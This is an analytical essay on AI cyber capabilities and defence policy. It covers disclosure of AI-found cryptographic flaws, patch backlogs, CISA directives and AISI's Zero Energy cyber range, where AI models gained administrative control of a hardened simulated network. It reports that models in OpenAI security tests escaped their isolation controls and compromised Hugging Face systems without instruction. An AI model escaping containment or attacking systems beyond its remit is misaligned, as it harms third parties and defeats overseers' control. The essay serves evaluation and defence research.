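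Supporters of restricted channels reply that small organisations need the fix more than they need the finding. Whitehouse said that post-quantum encryption already protected about 70% of British internet traffic, and that people who use reputable services and automatic updates would "automatically get the uplift". The pump maker's browsers and cloud email would probably switch to it without anyone there noticing. Similarly, a patch the clearinghouse helped produce would protect every customer who installed it, including those who had never heard of the clearinghouse.

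The reply is convincing for software that updates itself, but it does not cover the pump maker's old remote-access device or a production-line controller whose supplier has gone out of business. The contractor would need to know that such machines used a weak algorithm, and briefing Cloudflare would not help with that. Public advice should therefore at least include the kinds of equipment to look for, even if it gives no reason.

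### Evidence that outsiders cannot check

Companies and officials can be wrong or exaggerate. Anthropic and OpenAI sell AI models, and a discovery of this size advertises how capable the models are. When the evidence is secret, independent experts cannot tell a major breakthrough from a modest one.

The cryptographer Matthew Green explains in *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) that some attacks are easy to check. If an attack recovers private keys in a few hours, as the July attack on a weaker version of HAWK did, the researchers can hand over the code and let anyone run it. An attack that only makes a cipher somewhat easier to break is harder to check. A computer-checked proof helps, but an expert still has to confirm that the theorem means what the researchers claim.

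A company can demonstrate a practical attack while keeping its method secret. Outside cryptographers could create a new key pair, publish only the public key, and ask the company to sign a message of their choice. A valid signature would show that the company could break the system. However, the test would reveal which system was weak, and it would not work for an attack that required too much computation to carry out.

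The usual alternative is to rely on trusted reviewers. Whitehouse's confirmation that the discovery was valid has some value, though the NCSC heard of the discovery from the NSA and works closely with that agency. Soghoian proposes briefing independent cryptographers and letting them speak publicly, with NIST speaking for the government. This would be better than the silence of early December, when, as Soghoian understood it, the experts who knew the details had promised not to discuss them.

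Auditors hired by AI developers may become another check. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026), six developers signed a White House accord on 29 September that included independent audits, and have agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December. The companies will choose and presumably pay these auditors, so their reports will be most useful if the auditors can publish them without the companies' approval.

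Evaluations raise a milder version of the same problem. Theo Bearman, another researcher quoted by Rosen and O'Brien, objects that the classified benchmark has no apparent role for independent evaluators and doubts that government testers alone can keep up with new models. If the benchmark contained an error like the faulty prompt in AISI's July tests, nobody outside the agencies could find it.

### The interests of those who control the channel

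The NSA breaks foreign codes as well as protecting American ones, so it may gain from a flaw that stays unfixed. In December, however, it urged people to abandon the weak systems. It now wants more control. Possible rules would require security clearances for AI work on cryptography and give the agency a "first look" at findings, according to a Reuters report relayed in *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 2026). Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have paused such work. In *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* (Geller, 2026), industry and independent experts say that controls on research would harm national security.

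The experts have the better argument, because American rules would not stop researchers in other countries and would delay defenders in learning of new weaknesses. Letting the NSA see findings first for a short, fixed period would be easier to justify than letting it decide whether anyone else ever sees them.

Developers have a stake in what testers report, and an institute that depends on voluntary access might soften a damaging finding to secure access to the next model. AISI's record is evidence against this, because it has published its findings on cheating and on GPT-6 Astra's unauthorised attacks. It lost access in September because of a White House request, and no developer is known to have withdrawn access over a critical report.

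The US government can also pressure a developer that refuses to cooperate. The Congressional Research Service notes that the administration, despite its generally voluntary approach, had required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. That power might make a developer more reluctant to withdraw from government testing.

Publishing findings lets outsiders see that AISI is independent. If CAISI had softened half of its unpublished evaluations, outsiders would not be able to tell. CAISI could reduce this concern without revealing anything useful to an attacker by publishing the model's name, the date, the headline score and whether the developer had asked for changes to the text of each evaluation. If the model's name was secret, CAISI could release the entry once the model was public.

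## The view that organisations lack the means to act, not advice

Some people think most organisations lack the money, staff, replaceable equipment and safe software from suppliers that they would need to act on security advice. Patching, multi-factor authentication and backups have been standard advice for years, and on this view a better-informed author could add little to it. Even if the government had briefed the pump maker's contractor on the weak encryption in December, the controller on the production line would still have come from a supplier that had gone out of business, and the pump maker would still have had to pay for a new one.

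On this view, it hardly matters whether AISI or the NCSC writes the guidance. The effort would do more good if it went into legal duties, better tools for defenders, and pressure on software companies.

### What British businesses do with advice

The best British evidence is the *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), an annual survey for the technology department (DSIT) and the Home Office. The research company Ipsos questioned a random sample of 2,112 businesses and 1,085 charities, mostly by telephone, and held 44 longer interviews. The survey excluded sole traders. Ipsos finished in December 2025, so the answers predate Mythos Preview and the ministers' letter.

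When interviewers asked businesses where they got advice on cyber security, only 1% named the NCSC, while 27% named an outside consultant or IT provider. Interviewers later read out a list of government schemes and campaigns, and 58% of businesses recognised at least one. Of those, 38% had changed something as a result and 46% had done nothing.

The share doing nothing had risen from 39% a year earlier. The list had gained two new codes of practice in that time, so the later group may include more people who had barely noticed any guidance, and the rise may not reflect growing indifference.

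The same figures can support the opposite conclusion. If 38% of the 58% acted, then about 22% of all businesses made a change after seeing government advice, or roughly 300,000 of the 1.4 million or so businesses implied by the survey. Even if many respondents overstated what they had done, guidance probably has some effect, and it is cheap to publish.

Many basic controls are still missing. Only 34% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within 14 days, 47% used two-factor authentication, and about a third monitored what users did. Larger businesses did much better:

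| | 1–9 staff | 10–49 | 50–249 | 250 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Had heard of Cyber Essentials | 14% | 25% | 56% | 64% |
| Had trained staff in the past year | 14% | 33% | 54% | 84% |
| Had a formal cyber security policy | 31% | 52% | 75% | 89% |

This pattern fits a shortage of money and staff. But larger businesses had also heard of more guidance, so the table cannot show whether small ones lack means or knowledge. Two-factor authentication often comes free with cloud email, yet only 43% of the smallest businesses required it, so cost is unlikely to be the main reason. The rest may have lacked staff with the time to set it up, or may not have known they should.

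The interviews contain evidence for both explanations. Someone at a small health and social care business said it could not simply find £18,000 for new computer systems. Other small businesses thought official guidance suited larger organisations and wanted simple instructions. Better-written guidance would help them, but not the business that could not afford new systems.

Some businesses may have the means to act but little reason to. Among those that had suffered a breach or attack, the median cost of the most disruptive one was £0, and 95% put the cost at £4,000 or less. A director could reasonably decide that new equipment was not worth the money. However, the survey is a poor measure of rare, very expensive attacks, and a company's own costs do not include harm to its customers. Where businesses have little reason to act, a legal duty or a demand from a customer would do more than a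 grant.

### Certificates and incidents

About 5% of businesses in the survey said they held a Cyber Essentials certificate, up from 3% a year earlier. That 5% would be roughly 70,000 of the 1.4 million businesses. Yet 24% reported having controls in all five areas the scheme covers, while only 17% had heard of it, so at least some businesses had the controls without knowing the scheme existed. The controls probably came from their IT providers or their software's default settings. Nobody checked the answers, but they are good evidence that security can improve without managers reading any guidance.

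Computer Weekly (2026) reported that the government began a campaign in February 2026 to persuade smaller businesses to use the scheme. The survey's fieldwork was too early to show whether the campaign worked.

It is harder to tell whether a certificate prevents attacks. Large businesses are the most likely both to hold one (35%) and to report breaches or attacks (69%, against 42% of the smallest businesses), so a simple comparison could make the certificate look harmful. Companies that monitor their networks also notice more attacks.

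DSIT's *Cyber security longitudinal survey* is better suited to the question because it tracks how organisations' practices change over several years and how those practices relate to incidents. But a company might get its certificate just after an attack, or in the same month that it hires a security manager. Offering free certification to a random half of the businesses that wanted it, and comparing the two halves a year later, would give a much clearer answer.

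The trial would also need a reliable measure of harm. In the longitudinal survey, 82% of medium and large businesses reported an incident in the past year, compared with 65% of medium and 69% of large businesses in the breaches survey. The two surveys took place within months of each other, so the gap probably reflects their different questions and samples more than any change in attacks. Insurance claims or confirmed losses would be a better basis for judging the certificate.

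### Flaws found faster than people fix them

Organisations can't follow advice to install an update until someone has written it. Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which began in April 2026, gives selected organisations access to its strongest models so they can find flaws in their software. Anthropic also looks for flaws in open-source software, whose code anyone can read and volunteers often maintain, and keeps a public ledger of what it finds.

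By early November the ledger had 7,349 entries. VulnCheck, which sells information about vulnerabilities, reported in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) that only 217 were marked as fixed, and only 15 of those had gained the label since September. Of the rest, 4,866 had been reported to the maintainers, 193 had not yet been reported, and about 2,000 were withdrawn or duplicates, according to Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026).

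Anthropic's own total is higher. The headline count on the dashboard of Anthropic (2026) is 629 patched flaws out of 5,087 reported, whereas VulnCheck counted only individual ledger entries marked as fixed. The fixed share is therefore about 4% by VulnCheck's count and 12% by Anthropic's. An earlier version of the dashboard, which Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, copied to a mailing list in May, shows how the backlog grew:

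| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Between those dates Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and maintainers patched about three. At that rate they would need nearly four years to clear the backlog, even if Anthropic reported no more.

Not every report in the backlog describes a real danger, however. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports straight to maintainers without an outside check and warns that these may include false positives. The curl project, which makes a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 reports, rated six as low severity and had yet to assess the other nine. Of the 442 flaws credited to Anthropic in the public catalogue, VulnCheck knows of only two that attackers have exploited. That is reassuring about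 the published flaws, but it is little evidence about those that remain secret, which attackers may find with their own models.

The main constraint is a shortage of skilled people. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that the company had found more than 29,000 possible flaws but had reviewed only about 6,000 by hand. Its new service offers projects free scans, but maintainers have to sort the results themselves.

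Large suppliers have coped better. Anthropic reported that one release from Palo Alto Networks, a security company, had over five times the usual number of patches, and that Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, points out that the ledger omits fixes companies make to their own products, so the 217 understates what the programme achieved. The contrast supports the view that means matter most, because companies with paid security teams turned findings into patches while open-source projects built up a queue of findings.

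AI could eventually write the patches too. Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, in *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on six serious and complex flaws. A patch counted as a success only if it closed every known route of attack without wrongly changing how the program behaved. Both models had low success rates, often fixing only some of the vulnerable code or adding checks that passed the tests without fixing the underlying cause. Newer models may do better, and six difficult flaws don't represent all flaws, but in mid-2026 a maintainer still needed an experienced engineer to check the work.

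### Binding duties

Governments can try ordering organisations to act if they ignore advice. On 10 June, CISA (2026) issued Binding Operational Directive 26-04, which tells federal civilian agencies to fix high-risk vulnerabilities quickly and postpone lower-risk ones. Permission to postpone helps agencies with few staff by freeing them for urgent work. According to Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*, CISA linked the directive to AI, which finds more flaws and leaves less time to fix them before attackers strike.

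HSToday's *CISA Issues New Directive Improving How Federal Agencies Prioritize the Reduction* lists the four things an agency has to consider:

- whether the affected system is exposed to the internet
- whether the flaw is on CISA's list of those that attackers already exploit
- whether an attacker can automate the attack
- how much control a successful attack gives.

In *美國CISA改漏洞管理規則，最高風險漏洞3天內須修補*, written for a Taiwanese technology site, 陳 (2026) reported that the answers lead to a deadline of three, 14 or 60 days, or let the agency wait until the next system upgrade. A federal agency in the pump maker's position would have three days, including weekends, to fix its remote-access device if attackers were already exploiting the flaw with automated tools. Cyber Essentials would allow the pump maker 14 days. An agency that cannot patch in time can switch the system off or take it off the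 internet.

CISA gave agencies 180 days, until 7 December 2026, to apply the directive in full, so it is too early to measure the effect. But agencies have already had to work to short deadlines. On a Tuesday in October, DiMolfetta (2026) reported an order about PHP, a language that runs many websites, in *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws*.

Earlier directives are a reason for doubt. More than 75% of federal civilian agencies missed CISA's deadline for securing their cloud services, according to an inspector general's report described in *Watchdog finds most agencies failed to meet CISA cloud security orders* (Starks, 2026). The inspector general noted that CISA has no power to compel them. SecurityWeek adds that the 2021 directive on exploited flaws carried no penalty for lateness. A "binding" directive may therefore put more pressure on agencies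 than advice does, but less than a fine would, mainly by making delays visible to officials.

Organisations in general have also been slow to act on CISA's public list of exploited flaws. Tenable, which sells tools for finding vulnerabilities, cites Verizon's finding that organisations fully fixed only 26% of the listed flaws in 2025, down from 38% the year before. This is some of the best evidence that better advice is not enough, because organisations can already see from the list which flaws attackers are using.

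The new directive may reach some companies through contracts. It does not bind federal contractors, but agencies must review their agreements with contractors that run or support their systems, according to the law firm Wiley's *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026). FedRAMP (2026), which approves cloud services for federal use, is requiring suppliers to adopt matching rules by 7 December. A supplier that speeds up patching for the government may do so for its other customers too, unless it runs a separate government service.

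Britain's equivalent effort is less advanced. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill had not become law by October. The Cabinet Office says ministers are considering changes that could cover autonomous AI systems that escape human control. Ministers are also looking at how operators could report near misses. The bill has not yet made any organisation safer, and even if it passes, the pump maker's contractor could be too small to fall under it.

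Imposing a duty on organisations also does not give them the money to meet it. A hospital with a fixed budget that has to replace old machines may take the money from other security work or from patient care. Supporters of binding rules therefore usually want funding as well. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes that Congress require or strongly encourage thorough checks of government and private networks, and pay for help for small businesses, local utilities and open-source projects.

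### CISA's capacity

CISA would have to carry out much of such a programme in the United States, and it is itself short of staff. It had lost about a third of its workforce since the start of 2025, according to Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack*, published shortly before the executive order of June 2026. President Trump's next budget proposed cutting up to $707 million and 766 more jobs. CISA had not replaced its chief AI officer, and it did not get early access to Mythos Preview when other agencies did.

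An industry source told Axios that the cuts and uncertainty about CISA's future had made it harder for companies to know whom to share threat intelligence with. Another described the agency as "at the table, not in the game". CISA's acting director, however, planned to hire more than 300 people for essential roles, and some experts doubted that the agency had protected critical infrastructure well even before the cuts.

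CISA still issued its directive in June, but writing rules takes fewer people than helping hundreds of water companies follow them. The cuts therefore limit the practical help that this view calls for more than they limit guidance. Even if Congress voted money for small utilities, CISA might lack the staff to show them how to use it.

### Strong models for defenders

Governments can also give defenders the same AI tools that attackers may use. The UK government reports that the first British pilot, the month-long search of the government's public code, found 407 weaknesses. The most serious could have let an outsider log in without permission, obtain data or run commands on government systems. Departments fixed all the critical weaknesses and found no sign that anyone had exploited any of the 407.

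In one case, an outsider could have hidden commands in a comment on a proposed code change and made the government's automated build system run them. The attacker might then have stolen passwords and keys or altered the service's code. Because this flaw was in a real service, it is better evidence of practical value than a puzzle score.

Tokens for the month cost £13,000, or about £32 per finding. This excludes wages, and people had to check the results. One team passed each piece of code through six AI agents, each challenging the previous one's work, and then had a person check every line. The government concluded that "finding isn't the same as fixing", because each weakness still had to go through the normal process for writing and releasing a patch.

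The first pilot and a second one helped identify and fix more than 1,000 potential vulnerabilities, according to the Cabinet Office, and the government is extending the work. This is the best result so far from any alternative to guidance. It shows that departments with developers and specialist help can use strong models well, but not that the pump maker can, because it writes no software and needs someone to install other companies' patches.

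Bug-hunting AI is becoming easier to access for organisations that can use it. Todd reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that Anthropic merged its two programmes for defenders in October into one with three levels of access. Security experts told Todd that fixing flaws was still the bottleneck. Most organisations would probably benefit more from another engineer than from a stronger model.

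### Safer software from suppliers

Holding software suppliers responsible would require the least of small organisations. If the maker of the pump company's remote-access device found a flaw and sent out an automatic update, every customer would benefit without the contractor having to decide anything.

Customers put little pressure on suppliers to do this. Only 22% of the businesses in the breaches survey gave security a lot of weight when buying software, and 15% reviewed the risks from their immediate suppliers. The UK government published a Software Security Code of Practice in 2025 for companies that develop or sell software, but it is voluntary, and only 22% of businesses had heard of it.

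Governments have more influence as customers. CSIS wants the US government to set a security baseline for the software it buys and raise it as attackers improve. FedRAMP's new patching rules are a small example of how this could work, but their deadline is only now arriving. The case for making suppliers responsible is strong, but there is still little evidence that any government has done so on a large scale.

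The model fits neither hard case well. A supplier that has gone out of business cannot update its old controllers. Volunteers who give their code away have no sales contract that users could enforce, and a legal duty might lead them to stop. Public money or help from the large companies that use their code would suit volunteers better.

### What rules and budgets still need

Defenders of guidance reply that all these alternatives depend on a written standard. A regulator cannot penalise a company for poor security until somebody has written down what good security is. When Ofcom wrote to operators in April 2026, it could point to the NCSC's Cyber Assessment Framework. CSIS emphasises money and legal requirements, but it also builds its proposals on NIST's Cybersecurity Framework.

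Supporters also argue that organisations can act without new funds. Liz Lloyd, the cyber minister, told reporters that "businesses are not powerless" and named the NCSC's free guidance as one practical step, according to ITPro's *'Depressingly familiar'*. The finding that 22% of businesses made a change after seeing official advice supports her claim.

The reply shows that somebody must write and maintain a good standard, but it is a weaker argument for more guidance. The UK already has Cyber Essentials and the Cyber Assessment Framework, and a legal duty could refer to either. The gaps are in the evidence about what organisations should do first and how quickly, and institutes can help to fill them.

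CISA's directive requires agencies to judge whether an attacker can automate an attack. The ExploitBench results showed that AI models change the answer. CAISI could help by running models against newly listed flaws and telling CISA which ones the models can exploit without expert help. Those flaws might then get a three-day deadline, while agencies could safely leave some others for later.

AISI could do something similar for defensive tools by extending the two-week search of its own cloud systems described in *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI*. According to the UK government, AISI's research suggests that many models just below the frontier can scan code about as well as the best ones if people design the process well. A local council could therefore start with a cheaper model instead of waiting for access to a restricted one.

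An institute could also test whether the patches that models write are safe to install, repeating the work of Mierczuk and colleagues with each new generation of models. The most useful figure for a small organisation would be staff hours per flaw fixed. If one tool halved that figure, a finance director could compare the saving with the cost of another engineer.

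## Whether results from a simulated network apply to real organisations

Anyone who wants institutes to rank controls, flaws or defensive tools assumes that a model would act against a real company much as it does in a test. AISI's newest cyber range, Zero Energy, is the best place to check this because it has the defences that AISI's earlier ranges lacked. On 1 December 2026, AISI reported that two OpenAI models had broken into it in every run they completed.

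### The network

Zero Energy imitates the office network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it with SpecterOps, which had helped build earlier ranges, according to SpecterOps' *Cyber Ranges for AI*. The NCSC reviewed the network's security architecture.

AISI planted a route for the models to find in The Last Ones, but not in Zero Energy. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the technical report by AISI's Cyber and Autonomous Systems team, describes Zero Energy's aim as testing whether a model can discover and exploit a route by itself in a network that experts have reviewed. A model could therefore have failed in Zero Energy because there was no route through the network.

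The network described in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) runs on Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing accounts and permissions. Corporate, management and research machines each have a separate installation, so an intruder who takes over one should not automatically control another. Administrators do their sensitive work on a dedicated workstation, internal traffic is signed or encrypted, and each machine runs endpoint protection, software that blocks programs it recognises as malicious. The pump maker has no comparable defences, and Cyber Essentials does not require most of them.

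Each model started on a computer loaded with ordinary security-testing tools and connected to the network, but had no username or password. Its task was to gain administrative control of the research division's Windows machines, which it had to prove by recovering a scrambled version of the main administrator's password. AISI told the models nothing else, and they had no internet access.

### The results

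| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run ended early because of an unrelated fault in AISI's infrastructure. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes, about a third of the model's median time, and cost an estimated $50. Many headlines used the fastest time, and some coverage compared it with the five months AISI spent on the range. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that this compares passing a test with building one. The time human attackers would need to break in would be a much better comparison.

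AISI was surprised by how the models got in as well as by how fast. Both Astra models treated the network as a research problem, forming hypotheses about how its services worked, running experiments, and building or repairing their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its ranges before. Constantin reports that Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer". In April, Richard Horne of the NCSC had taken some comfort that new models were not finding new attacks. There is now less reason for that comfort, because fixing known flaws protects less against an intruder who can work out unfamiliar ones.

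GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve runs, which implies, with 95% confidence, that it would succeed at least 74% of the time on this network. But because every run used the same network, the results reveal almost nothing about the share of company networks on which it would succeed. For that question, the sample size is one. Even if AISI had picked the network at random, a single success would be compatible with a true share anywhere from 2.5% to 100%.

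The jump from no successes to a perfect score also exaggerates how much the models improved. If a network has one obstacle that an older model can't pass and a newer one can, a moderate gain in skill raises the success rate from zero to 100%. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found a smaller difference between the same two generations on real software and hardware. The success rate on hard challenges rose from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 39% for GPT-6 Astra, and on easy ones from 14% to 63%. AISI notes that Sol might have solved Zero Energy with more time, more tokens or different instructions.

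### The router error

The network's router also had a configuration error that AISI did not intend, which let a model pass off its traffic as coming from inside the network. The model could then reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. It still had no password, but AISI compares its starting position to that of an intruder already inside the network.

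The test's most serious limit is that it left out most of the first stage of an attack. The criminals targeting the pump maker would first have to get through the remote-access device or trick an employee into giving up a password. Zero Energy provides little evidence about how often a model could do either at a well-run company.

Even with AISI, SpecterOps and the NCSC involved, about as expert a group as any company could hire, the network went into use with a router that undermined its design. An architecture review can miss this kind of error because it checks the plan rather than what staff actually built, which is what an intruder attacks. Companies make similar mistakes, often on networks that nobody has reviewed.

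### Nobody watching

The range had automated endpoint protection but no security team, human or AI, to investigate alerts and remove the intruder. This made it easier for the models to succeed, mainly because they could fail any number of times.

Some invented numbers show how much this could matter. Suppose an attack has five steps, a single try at any step works 30% of the time, and the model gets up to ten tries at each. It will pass each step 97% of the time and complete the whole attack 87% of the time. Now suppose the model is just as skilled, but every failed try has a one-in-four chance of getting it thrown out. It will pass each step 63% of the time and complete the attack only 10% of the time.

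Nobody knows the real figures for Zero Energy, and a careful model might make fewer noisy mistakes if they had consequences. The limited evidence on this is mildly encouraging for defenders. GPT-6 Astra scored almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol on Irregular's tasks on evading detection, even though Astra was much better at breaking in.

Like the simulated network, many organisations have nobody watching for attacks. If the median run began at six o'clock on a Friday evening, GPT-6.2 Astra's would end before half past nine on Saturday morning and GPT-6 Astra's soon after noon on Sunday. A company that reads its alerts only in office hours would not find out until Monday. The absence of defenders is realistic for such a company but a large distortion for a bank with a staffed security desk.

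### Safeguards off

AISI ran this test with the developer's safeguards switched off, as in its other capability tests. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests designed to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also told *The Guardian* that it had tightened the safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra since the version AISI tested.

Safeguards affect who can carry out an attack, but they do not strengthen the network. A criminal who found a reliable way round them, or who had an equally capable open-weight model, would face the same network as in AISI's test runs. Because those runs lacked safeguards, their results overstate the present danger from ordinary criminals, but this does little to weaken the finding that the network's defences were inadequate.

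### The remaining differences

Zorz and Thesis9 list several other ways in which the range differed from a working company.

| Condition | Why it matters | Likely effect on the models |
|---|---|---|
| Credential Guard switched off | This Windows feature isolates login secrets in a machine's memory, but it clashed with AISI's virtual machines | Helped |
| Updates from before September 2026 | Suppliers had since fixed many flaws | Helped, if the route used one of those flaws |
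| Narrow goal | The models did not have to steal data, stay hidden or cause damage | Helped |
| Small network without old, forgotten systems | There were fewer ways in, but also less to search | Unclear |
| No cloud services | The models faced neither a cloud provider's defences nor a customer's mistakes in using them | Unclear |
| No real users | Nobody could fall for a trick or leave a password in a shared file, though nobody could notice anything odd either | Probably hindered |
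| No internet access | The models could not look things up or download tools | Hindered |

Credential Guard might have slowed the models as they moved between machines, but it does not protect the central store of passwords on the servers that check logins, so it might not have protected the final target. The missing updates could matter more. Horne said in early November that major suppliers were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, according to Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*. A network that is two months behind is therefore missing many fixes. Such a network is fairly typical, since only about a third of British businesses have a policy of installing updates within 14 days.

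AISI could settle both points by repeating the test on a version of the range with current updates and Credential Guard working. If the models still succeeded, that would answer two of the sceptics' better objections. Another 12 runs at GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost would come to about $2,000 in model use, though AISI might have to rebuild part of the range to get Credential Guard working.

The lack of cloud services is harder to fix and affects more organisations. AISI writes that "a fully on-premises network is unusual today". The pump maker's email is in the cloud, where a large provider watches for suspicious logins on behalf of all its customers. But the pump maker's contractor could easily give an account too many permissions, the kind of mistake AISI found when it searched its own cloud systems. Results from Zero Energy do not show which of these two effects is larger.

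### Why AISI calls the result a floor

AISI describes its results as "a floor, not a ceiling" because its staff used a fixed scaffold and budget. They think that better software around the model, more tokens or a person steering it could all improve performance. They did not measure how much the models would help a skilled human attacker, though a criminal group would probably use a model that way, with someone stepping in whenever it got stuck.

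Outside evidence supports the point about scaffolds. The consultancy Booz Allen tested 18 models on breaking into what it calls a live network, and at first only Claude Mythos finished. *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a cheap piece of software around the models then closed the gap. An evaluator who stopped after the first round would have badly underestimated the other models.

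GPT-6.2 Astra's success rate on Zero Energy is already at its maximum, so extra money or human help could only make its attacks faster and cheaper, or get it through harder networks. The result is therefore a "floor" for the model's skill. It is not a floor for the danger to companies in general, because the reasons for thinking the result too low concern the attacker. A model can be more skilled than its score suggests and still fail against a network where somebody responds to the first alert, and the strongest reasons for thinking the result too high concern the defender.

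### What a company can conclude

Zero Energy shows that a network can pass expert review and still have a way through for attackers. AISI tested only one network, but one counterexample is enough to refute a general claim of safety. The experts approved a design with a correctly configured router and Credential Guard switched on, while the network the models attacked was weaker. A company could have the same problem, because it can never be certain that its staff built exactly what the reviewers approved.

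A company can also conclude that, if nobody responds, an intruder who is already inside its network may get far, even without a password and despite good internal barriers. The router error does not weaken this conclusion, because the models in effect started inside. The practical lesson is to plan for the outer defences to fail. The pump maker's directors might ask who would notice an intruder on a Saturday, and whether that person could disconnect the factory floor from the office.

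The test does not show that a model can enter any hardened company from the internet, because AISI used one network with no defenders and did not test a proper external start. Irregular's work gives further reason for doubt. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every completed run on AISI's simulated network, but it failed most of Irregular's hard tasks that used real products. It solved none of the most difficult challenges, which Irregular calls "elite", and did not succeed against fully hardened targets.

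The same distinction applies to OpenAI's rating of the models. AISI says its results support OpenAI's view that both Astra models meet the company's "Critical" threshold. Under OpenAI's definition, a model meets that threshold if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened real-world critical systems, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. Zero Energy is good evidence for the second capability, although this target was less hardened than its designers had intended. It is no evidence for the first, which concerns many real systems.

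### The NCSC's reading

The NCSC accepted that the models had found and carried out a complex attack, and called the result "a significant step up in cyber capability". It also judged break-ins to real British networks "possible – perhaps likely", a judgement AISI had avoided making. KBY Technologies reports that this estimate covered only "a proportion" of networks, particularly those that fall short of the official schemes.

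That estimate is more cautious than it appears. British intelligence assessments conventionally use "likely" for a probability of roughly 55% to 75%, although a blog post need not follow that convention. More importantly, "a proportion" could mean 1% of networks or 60%. Britain has so many company networks that a capable model could almost certainly get into a few, so the claim is hard to disprove. The useful part is the description of which networks are most at risk.

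A network without the basic controls is weaker than Zero Energy in obvious ways, so a model that can get through Zero Energy will probably get through that network more easily. This argument would fail only if the differences between a real network and Zero Energy, such as its size or cloud services, hindered the model more than the missing controls helped it. That seems unlikely for a company with old software and shared passwords. Only 24% of British businesses in the government's survey said they had controls in all five Cyber Essentials areas, so the group most at risk could be large.

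Horne's warning in November fits this reading. He said the danger came from flaws that organisations had tolerated for far too long, which attackers could now find and use on a huge scale, rather than from new kinds of attack. An intruder may therefore not need the research skills that surprised AISI to break into most companies.

Even a low success rate would matter, because attempts are cheap. If every attempt cost $168 and one in 50 succeeded, an attacker would spend about $8,400 on model use for each successful break-in. Failed attempts could cost more than $168 each, since a model may keep trying until its budget runs out, and the attacker would also need a model without effective safeguards. But a ransomware gang could still profit even if each break-in cost several times as much.

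The NCSC may well be right that defenders could probably detect such attacks, but Zero Energy cannot confirm this because the range had no team to detect them. The NCSC's estimate must rest on its knowledge of how intruders behave in monitored networks, and perhaps on other tests. Detection also helps only if someone responds within the hours the attack takes.

### Models that reached real systems

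Some evidence about real networks comes from evaluations that went wrong. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real systems during security tests over the summer of 2026. In most cases they got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed login details.

The best-known case involved Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI was running internal cyber tests on models with reduced safeguards. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* says the models got round the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of both OpenAI's research systems and Hugging Face's. Nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI says Astra was not involved, so other models did this before Astra's release.

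These incidents show that models can succeed outside simulations. They also support the NCSC's emphasis on basic weaknesses. But they do not help anyone estimate how many companies are vulnerable, because nobody knows how many real systems the models tried and failed to enter. Technology companies that work with AI are also unusual targets, because their networks are large, complicated and constantly changing.

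### Tests that would narrow the gap

AISI plans to improve the next version of Zero Energy by giving it two separate starting points, one outside the network and one with a foothold inside. If a model succeeded in 11 of 12 runs from the inside but only 2 of 12 from the outside, companies would have good reason to spend more on their outer defences. If the two results were similar, they would have good reason to spend more on detection and recovery.

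*Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) criticised puzzle-style tests for representing defensive monitoring poorly and described plans for ranges with defensive tools. The Zero Energy range has such tools, but no people or AI agents to respond to an intruder. A proper test would put a security team on the network and record how long the team took to notice and remove the intruder.

AISI could do part of this without any new runs. It could give experienced analysts the activity records from its 23 successful attacks on Zero Energy and ask when they would have raised the alarm. For a fair test, it would have to mix in the traffic of a normal working day, because almost any activity looks suspicious on a network with no users.

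Tests on real networks, with the owner's consent, would be more convincing still. Security firms routinely do this with human testers, a practice called penetration testing. A commentary published by RUSI, a London defence think tank, cites a Stanford study in which an AI agent outperformed most human professionals at some types of penetration test in live company environments. This is better evidence of real-world ability than any simulated network can offer, but a penetration test usually measures how many weaknesses a tester finds, not whether the tester can complete an attack while defenders try to stop it.

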